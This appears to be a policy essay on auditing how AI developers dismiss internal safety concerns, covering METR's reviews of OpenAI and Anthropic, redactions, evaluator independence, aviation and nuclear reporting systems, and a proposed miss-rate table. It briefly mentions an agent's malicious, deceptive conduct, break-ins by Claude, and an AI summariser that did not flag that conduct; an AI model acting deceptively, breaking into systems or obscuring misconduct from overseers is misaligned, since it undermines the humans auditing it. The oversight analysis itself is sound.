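The reviewers relied heavily on AI to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself played a small part in the attack. One AI reader's summary did not make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive, though the reviewers had no evidence that this was deliberate. An auditor would still be wise to have another company's model read at least some of the records.

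OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version. According to the published report, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

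An evaluator can depend on a company without taking its money. METR acknowledges that it needs good relationships with developers and that fear of discouraging them from inviting outsiders in affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies, also discloses that METR offered participants a "silent exit option", was reluctant to contest redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

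These compromises may have been worth making to get a first assessment done. But an audit that produces a miss rate shouldn't let companies withdraw without anyone knowing. If those with bad results do, the published results will make the industry look better than it is.

In September 2026, Anthropic agreed to broader terms for METR's investigation of the break-ins by Claude. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. That could let METR look for earlier warnings and ask people what they did about them. The agreement lasts eight weeks unless both sides agree to extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs, though the wording would let either side refuse an extension.

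METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. Eight weeks from Anthropic's September 9 announcement would have ended in early November, and METR's list of posts, *Updates*, included no report on the incidents as of November 23. But the list is incomplete, since it omits the Hugging Face report from August.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would get access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can still require some redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that it can't veto METR's conclusions. Under the earlier terms described in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of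 the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could have blocked their review entirely, although it redacted nothing.

Giving up a veto doesn't help readers much if the company can still remove the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It also disagreed with the company publicly. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

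Readers of those reports have to take a lot on trust. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. Cotra, who was one of the METR researchers at OpenAI, also thinks it is premature to talk of auditing when companies don't make standardized claims that anyone could verify. An audit of dismissals avoids part of this problem because its main results are counts, which reveal few trade secrets, but reviewers still have to agree on what a real problem is.

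### Will people still write their concerns down?

Someone suing a company can use its log of dismissed concerns as evidence. An entry that records a warning, a decision to ignore it and "95% sure" would be especially useful to an injured user's lawyer. Staff who understand this may stop writing concerns down, which would lower the miss rate without making the models any safer. If 9 of the invented developer's 18 wrongly dismissed problems never entered the log, its miss rate would fall from 23% to 13% (9 out of 69).

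Abolishing the log wouldn't keep the concerns out of court, because people also raise them by email and on Slack. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring used email, and their warning ended up in The New York Times. A log that records sensible reasons for a decision could even help a company defend it if it turns out badly. But the fear is reasonable, and aviation has dealt with it by changing the rules.

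In December 1974, a TWA plane flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The crash helped bring about the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976.

Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send their reports to NASA, which can't punish them, rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can. NASA removes the names before it stores the reports. FAA rules prevent the agency from using the reports to penalize anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can usually also avoid a penalty if the FAA discovers it another way.

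NASA has received more than two million reports, so people will put mistakes in writing when they feel safe. But the reports are voluntary, and NASA warns that they can't show how common a problem is. An AI developer with a similar channel would still need a random sample of its dismissals. Removing names also prevents an auditor from going back to ask whether the reviewer understood the report. An outside organization could solve this by keeping the names and passing questions along.

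US law also bars the use of the safety board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. AI developers' concern logs have no comparable protection. A company could run the audit through its lawyers to keep some of the analysis privileged. But that wouldn't usually protect the underlying facts, and it would give the company a reason not to publish the results.

People also need a way to contest a dismissal they think is wrong. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee can file a *differing professional opinion* against an agency decision. A small panel that had no part in the decision reviews the objection, and the employee can propose candidates for one of the seats. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal.

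Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this process in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed it could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The panel disagreed, and he lost the appeal in 2014. The agency released the case file, so outsiders could read both the objection and the reasons for rejecting it, though this doesn't prove the agency was right. Outsiders know far less about most dismissed AI concerns. However, the process can't produce a miss rate, because it covers only dismissals that someone is willing to contest.

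Contesting a decision can feel dangerous. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

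The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't settle this without seeing OpenAI's policies, the findings of its investigation and the messages in question. A company must be able to act when someone mishandles secrets. But even if OpenAI was entirely right, other employees may now be more cautious about talking to outside evaluators, and an audit depends on those conversations. A developer should put in writing what staff may tell an auditor and through which channels, as Anthropic's agreement with METR does at least in part. The developer could also have someone outside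 the management chain review any plan to discipline a person who recently raised a concern.

### Gaming, cost and security

A company could reduce its miss rate to zero by escalating every concern. The invented developer would then catch all 78 real problems, but 922 of its 1,000 escalated concerns would be false alarms, compared with 40 of 100 before. A company should therefore publish the number of false alarms beside the miss rate. Staff could also mark concerns as escalated but barely investigate them, which would hide real problems among the false alarms, so the auditor should recheck a few of the escalated concerns that staff found to be groundless.

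Reviewing old decisions also takes skilled people away from testing the next model. If each recheck takes half a day, 300 would take 150 working days. Cutting the sample to 100 would save two thirds of that time, but if 2 of the 100 were real, the range for the miss rate would run from under 5% to about 50%. A better way to save time is to check 100 dismissals after each of three releases and combine the results, provided that triage works much the same way throughout. The rechecks don't have to happen in the weeks before a launch, when testers are busiest.

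Audits by outside evaluators still take up the developer's staff time, since staff have to find records and answer questions. METR thanked OpenAI's staff for doing so during "an unusually busy period". But the time spent on an audit may also help testing, because a dismissed concern that turns out to be real may well affect the next model too.

Some dismissed concerns describe weaknesses that nobody has fixed, so publishing them in full could help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold the details, but not counts such as "6 of 300 dismissals were wrong", which don't reveal how to break into a system. The developer can release more once it has fixed the problems.

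When a company redacts something for safety, it should say so. Anthropic gave a reason for each of the five redactions in its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, citing intellectual property for four and public safety for one. METR (2026) reviewed those reasons in March. It thought one of the four intellectual property redactions was only commercially sensitive, but it agreed that none of the five passages would have added much to the public's understanding. If an outsider who has read the redacted passages checks the stated reasons, readers can see how often "public safety" is the real one.

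Sharing the full log with an evaluator makes the evaluator a target for attackers too. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for accessing public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. For the most dangerous material, the evaluator can work at the developer's premises, using the developer's equipment, as METR now does at Anthropic.

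### What the rules require

None of the three main sets of rules and commitments examined here requires a developer to review the concerns it dismissed, but each could help someone who wanted to do so.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to give employees who work on the most serious risks a way to report dangers anonymously. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly. Those updates would show an auditor what happened to each warning. The law also forbids retaliation against these employees and requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state.

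Its protections, though, mostly cover *catastrophic risks*, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A tester who thought GPT-4o was too flattering would probably not be protected. The law requires developers to describe their use of outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to hire any.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary and helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter asks developers of the most capable models to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and to keep records of their evaluations and safeguards for years. After a serious incident, they should report the chain of events and the root cause to the AI Office. This provision comes closest to requiring a trace-back, because a thorough root-cause analysis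 would include earlier warnings. But it applies only after serious harm, and it doesn't ask developers to sample the dismissals that seemed to turn out fine.

In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and it is not yet clear what the auditors will examine. The standards would be a natural place to require each company to keep a log of safety concerns and let its auditor review a sample of the dismissed ones.

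### The minimum table

A developer could publish the results of an audit in a seven-row table. The figures here are for the invented developer, and the last row is an example of what that developer might do.

| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| Concerns raised | 1,000 |
| Concerns dismissed | 900 |
| Dismissals sampled at random and rechecked | 300 |
| Dismissals found wrong | 6 real problems, with no cases undecided |
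| Estimated miss rate and 95% interval | 23% (13% to 37%) |
| False alarms among escalated concerns | 40 of 100 |
| Changes made | Fixed 5 of the 6 problems; the sixth is due by March 1. Triage can no longer close a concern as "not reproducible" after fewer than 50 attempts |

Readers can recalculate the miss rate from these numbers. If the auditor sampled some groups more heavily than others, readers will need the rows for each group to calculate it correctly.

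A note under the table should define "concern" and "real problem", because a company could otherwise improve its figures by changing a definition. The note should also give the period covered, name who drew the sample and who judged the cases, and state whether the developer could have stopped publication or removed any of the results.

The row for changes should include the problems the developer has decided not to fix, and why. These decisions are new dismissals, so they go back into the log for the next audit to sample.
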